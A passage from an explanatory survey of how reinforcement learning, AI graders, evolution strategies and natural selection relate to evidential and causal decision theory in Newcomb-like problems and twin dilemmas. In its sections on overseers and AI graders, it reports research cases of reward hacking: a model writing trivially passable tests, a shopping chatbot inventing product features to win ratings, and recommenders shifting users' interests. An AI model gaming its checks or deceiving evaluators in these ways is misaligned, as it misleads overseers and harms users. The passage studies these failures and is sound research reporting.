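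Failure to converge can also help the agent. Suppose an ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.01 faces Newcomb's problem, averages all its past rewards from each action, and currently prefers one-boxing. Its average for one-boxing is about 9.9. When it occasionally tries two-boxing, the closed box is nearly always full and it gets 15. Once the average for two-boxing passes 9.9, the agent prefers two-boxing. It now two-boxes 99% of the time, so the predictor nearly always leaves the closed box empty and two-boxing pays 5. A few such rewards bring the average back below 9.9, and the agent returns to one-boxing. In the long run, about one reward of 5 offsets each reward of 15, so the agent two-boxes in only about 2% of rounds and earns nearly 10 per round.

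The starting point matters a lot here. If the same agent first tries both actions equally often, its averages begin near 5 for one-boxing and 10 for two-boxing, so it prefers two-boxing. The average for two-boxing then falls towards 5, but the agent keeps two-boxing because the average for one-boxing falls as well, now that the box is empty whenever the agent one-boxes.

None of this contradicts the theorem, because the policy of the agent that mostly one-boxes keeps flipping and never converges. Its behaviour is also consistent with Bell and colleagues' results on long-run frequencies. They show that if such an agent keeps taking several actions a fixed share of the time, those actions must earn the same when taken consistently. One-boxing earns 10 and two-boxing 5, so a lasting mixture is impossible. But an agent may keep trying two-boxing at a rate that shrinks towards zero, because two-boxing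 earns less as a standing policy. A related lag between policy and estimates can explain why a Q-learner in another experiment kept cooperating with its past self.

### Doing what has worked well

*Doing what has worked well in the past* (Oesterheld, 2018) seems to reach the opposite conclusion from Bell and colleagues, who include Oesterheld. Oesterheld considers an agent that follows the "law of effect", which means that in a Newcomb-like problem it takes whichever action has been followed by high rewards in similar problems. He shows that this leads to EDT and describes the result as trivial to prove. The average reward after an action is an estimate of the expected reward conditional on that action, which is what EDT maximises.

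Q-learning in Newcomb's problem also compares average rewards. Whether it one-boxes depends on whether the prediction tracks the agent's actual act or only the probabilities in its policy. Suppose that with probability c the predictor foresees the act itself, and otherwise it draws a fresh sample from the policy. The averages are then:

- one-boxing: 10c + 10(1 − c)p
- two-boxing: 5 + 10(1 − c)p

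The difference is 10c − 5, whatever p is. The learner therefore comes to prefer one-boxing, which has the higher average, if c is above ½, and two-boxing if c is below ½. Bell and colleagues study the case c = 0, while at c = 1 the predictor is always right about the act. A causal decision theorist takes both boxes at every value of c, so the same learning rule fits EDT and conflicts with CDT when c is above ½, and agrees with CDT when c is below ½.

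At c = 0, EDT's recommendation depends on whether the agent knows p. If it does, its act is no further evidence about the prediction, and it takes both boxes. If it is unsure of p, its act is evidence about its policy and so about the prediction, and it may take only one. A learner whose averages come from a single fixed policy resembles an agent that knows p, while a learner that pools experience from many policies resembles one that is unsure of p. The ε-greedy agent that mostly one-boxes pools experience in this way. Nearly all its one-boxing happened while one-boxing was its preferred action, so its average for one-boxing reflects a full box.

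The timing of the randomisation also matters. In Mandal's model, an agent with a mixture of policies draws one at the start of each episode, and the environment responds to the policy drawn. If the agent draws between "always one-box" and "always two-box", the act reveals the policy, and the averages are 10 for one-boxing and 5 for two-boxing. If the environment responded to the proportions of the mixture instead, a case Mandal sets aside, the averages would again be 10p and 5 + 10p, and two-boxing would look better.

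Bell and colleagues explain the disagreement with earlier work in a similar way. Earlier researchers mostly studied learners that assign a value to whatever the agent chooses, often a whole policy, and such learners converge to the option with the highest evidential expected utility. Bell and colleagues study learners that choose policies but assign values to actions. They say a network could in principle avoid the problem by learning to predict a policy's return from the policy itself, but that it remains to be seen how practical this is.

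### Who computes the reward

So far the reward has been the money in the boxes. In many training set-ups, however, a person or another model judges what the agent did and then assigns the reward. Oesterheld's analysis of approval-directed agents covers such cases. An overseer scores these agents by estimating, either evidentially or causally, how well things have gone.

Take Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is right 90% of the time, $1,000 in the transparent box and possibly $1,000,000 in the closed one. Suppose first that the overseer sees how much money the agent made and uses that amount as the score. The overseer has nothing to estimate, so its decision theory makes no difference. An EDT agent expects a score of 900,000 from taking only the closed box and 101,000 from taking both, so it takes only the closed box. A CDT agent assigns the same probability f to the closed box being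 full whichever choice it makes. It expects f × 1,000,000 from taking only the closed box and 1,000 more from taking both, so it takes both.

Suppose the money goes directly to something the overseer cares about, and the overseer sees only which boxes the agent took. An evidential overseer gives a score of 900,000 for taking one box and 101,000 for taking both. A CDT agent will take one box, because its act causes the score, even though it doesn't affect what is in the boxes. A causal overseer gives 1,000 more for taking both boxes, so even an EDT agent takes both.

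| What the overseer sees | Agent | Evidential overseer | Causal overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The money | EDT | one box | one box |
| The money | CDT | both boxes | both boxes |
| Only the act | EDT | one box | both boxes |
| Only the act | CDT | one box | both boxes |

A causal overseer who sees only the act cannot both give accurate scores and train the behaviour it wants. After the agent has taken one box, even a causal decision theorist agrees that there is probably a million dollars in it, so an accurate score would be the evidential one. An agent trained on accurate scores will learn to take one box, which the overseer considers a mistake.

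We can also put a learner in the place of Oesterheld's agent. If the overseer bases the score on the money received and the predictor uses only the policy's probabilities, a Q-learner whose policy converges will take both boxes. If the overseer instead gives each act a fixed score, the learner's environment is no longer policy-dependent, and both Q-learning and a policy gradient will favour the act with the higher score. The predictor then affects learning only through the overseer's beliefs about it. If the overseer has a good estimate of the agent's policy and the predictor uses only that policy, the overseer learns little more about the box from the act, so even an evidential overseer will score two-boxing higher.

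Oesterheld recommends that designers who want to leave such questions to the overseer have it assign its score before it sees anything new about the world. This makes the reward less accurate, which may slow the agent's learning. If the overseer looks at both the act and the world, the designers need to align the decision theories of the overseer and the agent.

### Training with AI graders

The question has become more practical as developers use more language models as graders. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a shift in the later stages of language model training, from automatic checks of mathematics and code to language models that score answers against weighted rubrics. When a judge reads an answer and has to guess how useful it will be, the score depends on the judge's own prediction rather than on an observed result, such as the one an automatic check gets by running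 a program. On Oesterheld's analysis, the judge's decision theory then determines what training rewards.

Suppose a judge scores an assistant's decision to cooperate with a copy of itself before the copy has replied. The judge will score defecting higher if it treats the copy's reply as fixed, and cooperating higher if it treats the decision as evidence of the reply. Either way, the model trained on those scores may pick up a disposition that its developers never chose. *Judging the Judges* (2026) notes that researchers consistently treat the judge as a fixed implementation detail, usually a single model.

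Other cases show that training follows the judge. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models were trained with ordinary language-model judges. Their scores from the judge used in training kept rising, while their scores from a better "gold-standard" judge began to fall. The experiment was about the quality of answers, so applying it to decision theory is an inference, but the result suggests that a judge's peculiarities can get into the policy.

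Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, use overseers' forecasts for a reason unrelated to Newcomb's problem. They worry that an agent rewarded for outcomes will find multi-step ways of getting reward that its overseers neither want nor understand. They therefore optimise each step only for its own reward, which includes the overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests and then code that had to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that were trivially easy to pass. The model trained with MONA got lower measured rewards but did better on high-quality tests it had not seen.

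Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of ways to make the forecast. At one end, the overseer asks whether the step would help if the overseer had to finish the task. At the other, the overseer plays out the whole episode in the real environment and rewards the agent for the result, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. They consider the forecasting end safer, though an agent trained that way may miss good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. They don't recommend the method for current systems. Moving from forecasts towards outcomes also shifts influence from the overseer's decision theory to the agent's, or to whatever the learning rule rewards.

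Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue for the opposite change, because an AI system can manipulate an evaluator's forecast. They trained chatbots to advise shoppers played by another language model. When the shopper rated the advice immediately, satisfaction rose during training, but the real value of the purchases fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two products had a screen resolution that neither had. When the shopper saw a simulated outcome of the purchase before rating the advice, the real value became positive.

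A simulation still leaves the decision-theoretic question open, because the simulator has to fill the closed box somehow. Liang and colleagues want the simulated state of the world to be independent of what the chatbot said, for instance by leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt. This makes sense for shopping, since a sales pitch does not change a television's resolution. In Newcomb's problem, though, a simulator that fills the box independently of the agent's act will always give two-boxing $1,000 more, as a causal overseer would. A simulator that infers from the act what the predictor probably expected will favour one-boxing.

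### A learner with the predictor in its model

Another approach is to give the agent a model of how the environment depends on its policy. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built a small agent of this kind in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026). Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of decision-making for agents whose hypotheses may not include the true world. It separates uncertainty that an agent can express as probabilities from "Knightian" uncertainty, which it cannot. To handle Knightian uncertainty, the agent considers a set of possible models and judges each policy by its lowest expected return across them.

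In Newcomb's problem the agent goes through a grid of candidate policies. For each one, it calculates the expected return in the world as it would be if the agent had that policy. It then picks the best policy and samples an action from it. Aryal and colleagues put 1 in the transparent box and either 10 or nothing in the closed one. A predictor with accuracy A, between 0.5 and 1, reads the policy and predicts one-boxing with probability

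q = (2A − 1)p + (1 − A).

The policy's expected return is 10q + (1 − p), which changes with p at a rate of 10(2A − 1) − 1. This rate is positive when A is above 0.55, so the agent should always one-box with a predictor more accurate than that and always two-box with a less accurate one. It did so in simulations. Aryal and colleagues report that the same approach finds the best policy in Death in Damascus and the coordination game.

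The agent differs from a Q-learner in what it knows at the start, not in how well it learns. It has the full table of payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, and Aryal and colleagues say plainly that it has nothing to learn in this problem. A Q-learner receives only its own acts and rewards. The worst-case reasoning also makes no difference when the agent knows the whole set-up. An ordinary planner that had the same model of the predictor and maximised expected return over whole policies would make the same choices.

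Worst-case reasoning does matter in other experiments, where it helps under some conditions and hurts under others. In one, the agent repeatedly chooses between two options, and in "risky" worlds the option that usually gives the higher reward occasionally gives a loss of 1,000. Aryal and colleagues compared the infra-Bayesian agent with greedy agents that used ordinary Bayesian probabilities, and measured regret, the shortfall from the best policy's reward. When 99% of worlds were risky but the Bayesian agent's prior put the share at 1%, its median regret was 609.6, against 9.6 for the infra-Bayesian agent. When only 1% of worlds were risky and the Bayesian agent's prior was correct, its median regret was 0.4, against 39.6 for the infra-Bayesian agent.

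The theory's rule for learning from observations is also relevant to updateless choice. An ordinary Bayesian agent drops the possibilities that an observation rules out, but an infra-Bayesian agent keeps their expected value as a constant added to its later calculations. In counterfactual mugging, an agent that has seen tails would still count the ½ × $10,000 that a policy of paying was worth on heads, as long as its model made Omega's prize depend on the policy. Paying would then be worth $4,950 and refusing nothing, just as before the toss, so the agent would pay. Aryal and colleagues have not tested this, since their implementation handles only single-state problems, and they leave decisions with several steps to future work.

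## Selecting whole policies: population-based training, evolution strategies and natural selection

A trainer can make several versions of a policy, run each one, and keep or imitate those that score best, instead of working out which sampled actions to reinforce. Population-based training, evolution strategies and natural selection all work this way. Because these methods score each policy as a whole, they can favour one-boxing and cooperation, but only if the predictors and copies that a candidate meets respond to that candidate rather than to the population it belongs to.

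### Whose copies each candidate meets

An evolution strategy makes candidates by adding small random changes to the current weights. It scores each candidate by its return and then moves the weights towards those of the high scorers. Suppose a change shifts a candidate's probability of one-boxing, cooperating or paying from p to p + d, where d is small and averages zero across candidates. The average of (return × d), divided by the average of d², then estimates how fast the return rises with p.

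In the notation U(p, q) used for policy gradients, q is the probability that the predictor or copy responds to. If the predictor or copy responds to the candidate's own changed weights, q moves by d along with p, and the estimate is the full slope, ∂U/∂p + ∂U/∂q. If it responds to the rest of the population, q stays at the population's average whatever the candidate does, and the estimate is only the action slope, ∂U/∂p, which an ordinary policy gradient follows.

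In the twin prisoner's dilemma, which of two policies the trainer favors can depend on whom they play against. A policy that cooperates with probability p, against an opponent that cooperates with probability q, earns U = 2q − p. For example, one candidate might cooperate with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.4. If each plays against its own copy, they earn 0.6 and 0.4, so the more cooperative candidate wins. If each plays against a population that cooperates half the time, they earn 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, so the less cooperative one wins.

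In intermediate cases, where a share r of the responses are to the candidate itself and the rest to the population's average, the estimated slope is ∂U/∂p + r × ∂U/∂q.

| | Estimated slope | Selection favours the updateless act when |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | −5 + 10r | r is above ½ |
| Twin prisoner's dilemma | −1 + 2r | r is above ½ |
| Counterfactual mugging | −½ + 5r | r is above 1/10 |

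An evolution strategy has no special difficulty with counterfactual mugging because, unlike a policy gradient, it doesn't need to assign credit to an action. A candidate that would pay on tails collects more on heads, which raises its score and moves the weights towards it. The trainer doesn't need a record of the predictor's samples or a model of how the predictor responds.

Because the changes are random, the trainer is in effect running an experiment that measures the causal effect of changing the weights, including any effect through the predictor. A causal decision theorist choosing the weights before the predictor examined them would want to know this same effect.

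A test can easily leave out the response slope by accident. Suppose a carmaker tests twenty driving styles. If it gives each style to a few cars in the same city, other drivers learn what self-driving cars do on average, so the most timid style is tested among drivers who expect average timidity. If it gives each style its own city, drivers adapt to that style and the test includes their adaptation. Similarly, a trainer who tests each new candidate against a copy saved last week measures only the action slope, because that copy doesn't change with the candidate.

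### A dilemma against one's past self

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed experimentally that adding an outer loop can turn a learner that defects into one that cooperates. The researchers were concerned about systems that improve their scores by changing their own future inputs. A news recommender, for example, can predict clicks more accurately by learning about its users or by making its users more predictable. They called an incentive "hidden" if a learner behaves as though it were absent, and they wanted to know which training methods reveal such incentives.

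Their test is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays each round against its own previous move. It does not see that move. The rewards are:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | ½ | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by ½ and raises the next one by 1. If a policy cooperates with probability p, and the previous move was cooperative with probability q, its expected reward for the step is q − ½p − ½. This is half the twin dilemma's 2q − p, minus ½. Always cooperating gives 0 per step, and always defecting gives −½.

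Each policy is a single number, the probability of defecting. The inner learner adjusts it by REINFORCE with a discount factor of zero, so only the immediate reward counts. Krueger and colleagues wanted this learner to defect, because a learner that ignores the future has no reason to change its future inputs. They count a learner that mostly cooperates as failing the test.

The outer loop is population-based training. Many learners train in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment. Every T steps, the outer loop ranks them by their reward on the last step. It replaces the bottom 20% with copies of learners from the top 20%, including their policies and learning rates, and then randomly perturbs every learner's learning rate. It does not change the rewards.

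The learners almost never came to cooperate without the outer loop, but often did when it was added, especially in large populations and with short intervals. Krueger and colleagues expected these effects of population size and interval length. A large population is more likely to contain a few unusually cooperative learners, whose high scores get them copied, and short intervals give the outer loop more chances to copy them before the inner learner trains the cooperation away.

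A second test used supervised learning. The learner had to predict two random numbers that each averaged zero, so the most accurate prediction for each was zero. Predicting just above 0.5 for one number added about 0.25 to the expected squared error, but it removed the randomness from the other number at the next step, making that number easier to predict. This is close to the manipulation Demski described in *Partial Agency*. Ordinary gradient descent did not learn to do this, but learners under population-based training often did when the population was large.

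### Longer horizons and correlated moves

Krueger and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the outer loop has a longer horizon than the inner learner. If an interval lasts ten steps, a learner that cooperates on the ninth gets a higher reward on the tenth, which is the reward the outer loop evaluates.

This explanation is incomplete, because population-based training produced some cooperation even when the interval was a single step. Their other explanation is correlation. A learner whose policy is cooperative now probably cooperated on the previous step too, so it tends to have a better reward. The outer loop can therefore select for cooperation without information about the earlier move, because it scores the learner that made both moves.

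They ran a control experiment for each explanation. To test the effect of the longer horizon alone, they replaced population-based training with a REINFORCE outer loop that maximises the summed reward over the interval. The REINFORCE loop produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one step. The reward table makes this plausible. Cooperating at every one of T steps lowers the total reward by T/2, and only T − 1 of the benefits, worth 1 each, arrive before the interval ends, so the net gain is T/2 − 1. This is −½ for one step, zero for two and positive for anything longer. Unlike population-based training, REINFORCE credits the moves made within the interval, so at T = 1 it gives no credit to the earlier move that set up the reward.

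To isolate correlation, Krueger and colleagues used a Q-learner with a discount factor of zero, no outer loop, and a 10% exploration rate. It kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, and in ten of thirty runs overall. Some runs went on for 50,000 steps and the cooperation lasted, though they have not proved that it would last forever. They had given the learner a false memory of having defected after a defection and set the starting state to "cooperated". Without an initialisation of this kind, it always learned to defect.

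In their account, a learner following its usual preference tends to repeat its last move, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection weigh more heavily in its averages. But while the preferred move stays the same, exploration is independent from one step to the next and defecting still earns ½ more than cooperating, so the correlation must come from changes in the preferred move.

The learner's value estimates support this. In the cooperative runs, both estimates stayed near −0.07. Cooperating earns 0 after cooperation and −1 after defection, so about 7% of the cooperative moves must have followed a defection. Defecting earns ½ after cooperation and −½ after defection, so about 43% of the defections followed cooperation and 57% followed another defection. A learner must switch from cooperating to defecting about as often as it switches back, so these percentages imply that it cooperated about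 86% of the time, which fits the observed rate. The defections evidently came in runs because the learner's preference kept switching to defection and back, like that of the ε-greedy agent that mostly one-boxes in Newcomb's problem.

So of these three methods, only population-based training compares policies. The REINFORCE outer loop cooperates because its window is long enough to contain the benefit, and the Q-learner cooperates because its averages mix data from different policies. Cooperation in such an environment therefore doesn't prove that the training method selects whole policies.

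### Moving learners between environments

To hide the incentive again, Krueger and colleagues propose "context swapping". They train N learners in N copies of the environment and move each learner to the next copy after every step. A learner that cooperates then improves the environment for the learner that arrives next. If there are more learners than steps in an interval, the outer loop ranks the learners before any of them returns to an environment it has improved.

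In the table above, this sets r to about zero. The candidate still loses reward by cooperating, but its reward also depends on a neighbour's earlier move. Krueger and colleagues point out that cooperating also raises the neighbour's score, and the two are competing to be copied.

Context swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, and the Q-learner no longer cooperated most of the time in any run. Small populations with short intervals were an exception. Ten learners with an interval of one step still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

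Population-based training already swaps contexts a little, because a copied policy takes over the environment of the learner it replaces. In an example from the paper's appendix, with an interval of one step and no inner learning, five learners all cooperate and earn 0. One of them switches to defecting and earns ½, so the outer loop copies it over a second learner. The new copy earns ½ because the learner it replaced had just cooperated, while the original defector earns −½ because it had just defected. The outer loop then copies the second defector over the original one.

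Krueger and colleagues say that this cycle repeats, but under their reward table it soon ends. Both defectors now act after a defection and earn −½, while the three cooperators still earn 0. The outer loop therefore starts replacing defectors with cooperators, and after a few more steps all five cooperate. Defection can spread only while defectors keep being placed in environments where another agent has just cooperated.

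Context swapping failed in a more elaborate simulation of a news recommender, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing users an article raised their interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Krueger and colleagues compared twenty recommenders trained with population-based training, at an interval of ten steps, with twenty trained without it. The outer loop, which selected for accuracy in predicting clicks, improved accuracy and sped up training, but it also made users' interests move faster and further and the mix of users change sooner. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically made up almost the whole audience.

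The environment's designers built in some shift, so the informative comparison is between recommenders of equal accuracy. Population-based training was associated with less shift than ordinary training below about 60% accuracy, and with more shift above that level. Krueger and colleagues infer that only fairly strong recommenders can take advantage of the incentive. Swapping made no significant difference to the shift under population-based training, and it mostly hampered learning under ordinary training. The researchers think swapping doesn't suit this environment because its copies diverge, so a recommender that has learned one audience may have to serve a quite different one.

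### Free-riders

Demski discussed with a commenter whether evolutionary methods generally favour far-sighted models. The commenter imagined a model that makes a series of predictions. The labels in the first round are random, so no model can do well on them. A large value of one parameter leads the model to make first-round predictions that happen to make the second round easier, but the parameter has no effect on its second-round predictions. Gradient descent creates no pressure to increase this parameter, as Demski had argued in *Partial Agency*. The commenter thought an evolutionary method would increase it, since models with a large value would do better in the second round.

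Demski asked why those models in particular would do better. If the whole population faces the same second round, every model gets the easier examples, including models that did nothing to bring them about. The commenter agreed that the example failed and withdrew the argument.

The withdrawal was right for a population that shares one stream of data. In Krueger and colleagues' experiment, however, each learner has its own environment, so a learner that improves its future inputs benefits from them itself, and the commenter's prediction comes true. Context swapping recreates the situation Demski had in mind. Whether an evolutionary method produces far-sighted models therefore depends at least as much on how the trainer sets up the evaluations as on the selection rule.

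In the same discussion, Demski made the more general point that an evolutionary method has to decide which code to credit for each piece of feedback. The natural choice is whatever code was running when the feedback arrived. In a single stream of experience with no resets, this is already a short-sighted assumption, because a policy running today may get the credit for improvements that its predecessor made last month.

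### Assortment in biology

Biologists have long studied the same condition under the name assortment, meaning that cooperators meet other cooperators more often than chance would predict. In *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision* (1994), the philosopher Brian Skyrms argued that the right framework for evolution with correlated encounters is the one in Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision*, the classic statement of evidential decision theory.

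Skyrms (2002) gives the derivation in *Altruism, Inclusive Fitness, and "The Logic of Decision"*. If organisms pair up at random, we find a strategy's expected fitness by weighting its payoff against each opponent by how common that opponent is. These weights are the same for every strategy, like the P(s) in the formula for CDT. If encounters are correlated, we weight each payoff by the chance of meeting that opponent given that one plays the strategy, which is like the P(s | a) in the formula for EDT.

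Suppose cooperating costs an organism c and gives its partner b. Cooperators then have a fitness advantage when

[P(partner cooperates | cooperator) − P(partner cooperates | defector)] × b > c.

This is Hamilton's rule, which the biologist W. D. Hamilton introduced to explain altruism between relatives. The difference in brackets is the assortment r. With the twin dilemma's payoff of 2q − p, the benefit is 2 and the cost is 1, so cooperation spreads when 2r exceeds 1. An EDT agent values cooperating at 2 × P(copy cooperates | I cooperate) − 1 and defecting at 2 × P(copy cooperates | I defect). If its probabilities match the frequencies in the population, it cooperates under the same condition.

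None of this requires an organism to reason. A bacterium with no beliefs about its neighbours will do well by always releasing a useful enzyme if those neighbours are mostly its own descendants. Hamilton noted that the source of the correlation doesn't matter either. Altruists may meet because they are related, because they recognise each other, or because the gene that makes them altruistic also makes them prefer the same habitat.

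Krueger and colleagues' Q-learner also fits the rule if we treat its previous move as its partner. It had just cooperated before 93% of its cooperative moves and 43% of its defections, so r, the difference, is 0.5. The cost was 0.5 and the benefit 1, which put the learner exactly at the threshold, where both moves have the same average payoff.

Skyrms warns against a popular shortcut for games between relatives, which adds to an organism's own payoff its partner's payoff multiplied by their relatedness. In one game between clones, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 2 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 7 and leaves the cooperator 1. Clones have a relatedness of 1, so the shortcut adds the partner's whole payoff, giving each player 6 for mutual cooperation, 4 for mutual defection and 8 when they differ. This suggests that evolution would lead to a mixture of cooperators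 and defectors. But the shortcut counts outcomes, such as 7 against 1, that never occur between clones. A clone only meets its own type, so cooperators always get 3, defectors always get 2, and cooperation wins.

The match with EDT is limited because, as in Newcomb's problem, EDT's recommendation depends on whether an agent already knows its own policy. Selection compares types across a whole population, so it resembles an EDT agent that doesn't yet know which type it is.

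Isolated groups are another source of assortment. *Fruit of Preterition*, an essay on natural selection and AI, describes organisms that play prisoner's dilemmas on separate patches of ground. Defectors do better than cooperators within a patch, but patches of cooperators do better than patches of defectors. If the organisms on a patch can shut out defectors, police those that arise among them and suppress competition with one another, they may become unable to defect. Selection can then act on the patch as a single unit, and its members meet only partners that succeed or fail with them.

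The essay also shows that natural selection doesn't always favour the highest expected return. For example, suppose a tribe can live in a garden, where its numbers grow tenfold in 99% of generations and fall to zero in the rest, or on a heath, where they always grow by 10%. The garden's expected growth factor is 9.9 and the heath's is 1.1. But a tribe that stays in the garden will eventually die out, because growth factors multiply across generations and a single zero makes the whole product zero. An evolution strategy averages its candidates' scores instead of multiplying them, so it would choose the garden.

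### Decision rules in competition

Evolution can favour one-boxing even when players meet at random, provided the predictor can tell them apart. *An Indirect-Evolution Approach to Newcomb's Problem* (Albert and Heiner, 2001) shows this in a game between two populations, where predictors meet "predictees" at random and observe each one's type. Predictees of one type take their own predictability into account when calculating expected utility, and therefore take one box. The other type ignore it and take both. The paper's explicit causal analysis shows that the result needs no strange assumptions about causation, because a predictee's type influences both the prediction and the choice.

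*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) simulates competition between decision theories. Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs, including in a copy or a predictor. The agents play a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators get 7 each, two defectors get 4 each, and a lone defector gets 10 while the cooperator gets 1. The 10,000 players are FDT agents, causal decision theory (CDT) agents that always defect, and agents that always cooperate. They meet at random, and each receives a signal of its partner's type that is right 90% of the time.

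The FDT agents worked out that they should cooperate only with partners that appeared to be FDT agents too. In the first generation, which had equal numbers of each type, they earned 6.8 on average, against 6.1 for the CDT agents and 3.1 for the unconditional cooperators. In each generation, Topper copied 1% of the agents, removed 1% and gave 0.1% a random new type. High earners were more likely to be copied and low earners more likely to be removed, and the FDT agents took over the population.

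FDT agents needed signals with an accuracy of about 0.65 to take over. At 0.6 and below, they always defected and did no better than CDT agents. Hamilton's rule gives nearly the same threshold. The payoffs amount to a cost of 3 and a benefit of 6, so r, here the chance that two agents face the same decision, has to exceed ½. Suppose the unconditional cooperators have died out and the other two types are equally common. With an accuracy of 0.65, an agent that reads its partner as FDT is right with probability 0.65 / (0.65 + 0.175) = 0.79, and the partner reads the agent correctly with probability 0.65. This makes r 0.79 × 0.65 = 0.51. With an accuracy of 0.6, r is 0.45.

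FDT agents could also invade a population of mostly CDT agents, but only with mutation. Topper reports that the FDT agents began to cooperate with one another, and to take over, when the two types were about equally common. Without mutation, the ratio of CDT to FDT agents stayed at about nine to one.

Topper also tested a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. One always contains 1,000, and the other contains 10,000 if the predictor expects the agent to leave the 1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. When the predictor is right 99% of the time, an agent disposed to leave the 1,000 earns 9,910 on average, compared with 1,100 for an agent disposed to take everything. FDT agents, which leave the 1,000, quickly took over from CDT agents, even when the population began with only CDT agents and the first FDT agents had to arise by mutation.

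EDT was not among the competitors, but it would have lost here. An EDT agent that sees both boxes full takes both, because its choice gives it no further evidence about what they contain. When the predictor responds to each candidate, selection favours the updateless act even after an observation has made that act look worse. Selection therefore matches EDT only when the agent learns nothing relevant before it acts.

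These simulations show which dispositions succeed in these environments. They can't show that selection would produce agents that reason this way, because Topper wrote the decision rules by hand. In the first generation of the prisoner's dilemma, a simple instruction to cooperate on the right signal would have scored as well as the FDT calculation. The agents also had accurate knowledge of the signals and the population, which most evolved or trained systems would have to acquire.

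### Evolution strategies for language models

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) applied evolution strategies to language models with up to eight billion parameters. Until recently, researchers assumed that the method could not work on models this large because they have too many weights to change at random. At each step, Qiu, Gan and colleagues made a population of 30 candidates by adding random noise to all the model's weights, and scored each candidate's answers. They rescaled the scores to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, multiplied each candidate's noise by its rescaled score, and added the average to the model's weights.

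One of their tasks was Countdown, in which a model must reach a target number by arithmetic, for example making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. The evolution strategy raised a three-billion-parameter model from 10.0% correct to 60.5%, while the best reinforcement learning method they compared reached 32.5%. The advantage was much smaller for some models. A one-billion-parameter model reached 16.8% with the evolution strategy and 14.5% with reinforcement learning. They also trained models to give concise answers, and report that the evolution strategy was less prone than reinforcement learning to exploit flaws in the reward.

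Work on these methods has grown quickly since. *Cooperative Coevolution for Resource-Constrained Agentic LLM Post-Training* (2026) lists several successors, including one that builds each candidate's noise from a compact description so that a large population can run at once. It considers evolution strategies a viable alternative for language models but notes that they often need a lot of computing time. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that evolution strategies gave broader coverage of reasoning problems than a standard reinforcement learning method did, while *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) warns that models trained this way can lose abilities they already had. Researchers have also applied population-based methods to language models, as in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026).

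Nobody appears to have published a test of an evolution strategy on a language model in a policy-dependent task. The Countdown task is not policy-dependent, because the right answer doesn't depend on what anyone expects the model to say, and the conciseness task isn't either. So the prediction that an evolution strategy would train a language model to cooperate with its copies rests on the mathematics and on experiments with much simpler learners.

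Qiu and colleagues' procedure would probably pair each candidate with copies of itself by default. To save memory, each process holds one model, adds noise to its weights, scores it, and then subtracts the noise. In a twin prisoner's dilemma, having the same noisy model play both sides would use the least memory. Pairing it with a different candidate, or with the model before the noise was added, would require loading a second set of weights and would train defection.

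Each candidate always picks its most probable next word, so two copies given the same prompt give the same answer. A candidate playing itself would then score 1 if it cooperates and 0 if it defects. But if all 30 candidates make the same choice, their identical scores provide no training signal, so the noise would have to be large enough to change some candidates' decisions.

The closest evidence from language models comes from selection among finished models. *CoopEval* (2026) tests models in social dilemmas, pairing every model with every other. All the modern models consistently defected in the unmodified games. When the experimenters added mechanisms that can make cooperation worthwhile for a self-interested player, evolutionary pressure on the population increased cooperation significantly. Most of the models' stated reasons appealed at least partly to their own payoffs. A model in this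 population mostly meets models other than itself, so selection should do little to favor cooperation unless the rules of the game make cooperating increase a model's own payoff.

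## When causal reasoning within an episode endorses the best overall policy

A process that selects whole policies can find the one with the highest expected return without producing an agent that thinks about whole policies. An agent that considers only the causal effects of its present act may have no reason to depart from the best policy, even when planning ahead and deciding on the spot seem to conflict. The standard example is the absent-minded driver problem, which involves a forgetful driver and no predictor.

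### The absent-minded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a driver planning the journey home from a bar. The first exit from the highway leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. The second leads home, worth 4. Driving past both leads to a motel, worth 1. The two exits look alike, and at the second the driver will not remember passing the first.

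A driver who always exits gets 0, and one who always drives on gets 1. Randomising does better, because it gives the driver some chance of passing the first exit and taking the second. If p is the probability of driving on at a junction, the expected return is

4 × p(1 − p) + 1 × p² = 4p − 3p².

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Randomising helps only because the driver can face the same situation twice in one journey. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that when this can't happen, some deterministic policy does at least as well as any random one.

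Suppose the driver can't randomise and so plans to drive on at every junction. On reaching one, the driver thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second, so exiting seems to be worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, while the plan is worth only 1. The puzzle is that the driver now seems to have a reason to drop the plan, despite having expected to reach a junction and still wanting the same things.

### Reasoning at the junction

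To work out what a single act would cause, the driver needs self-locating beliefs, which are probabilities for each place in the episode where the driver might currently be. One rule makes each place's probability proportional to the number of times the driver expects to visit it. With p = 2/3, the driver visits the first junction once per journey and the second an average of 2/3 times, so the probabilities are 3/5 and 2/5.

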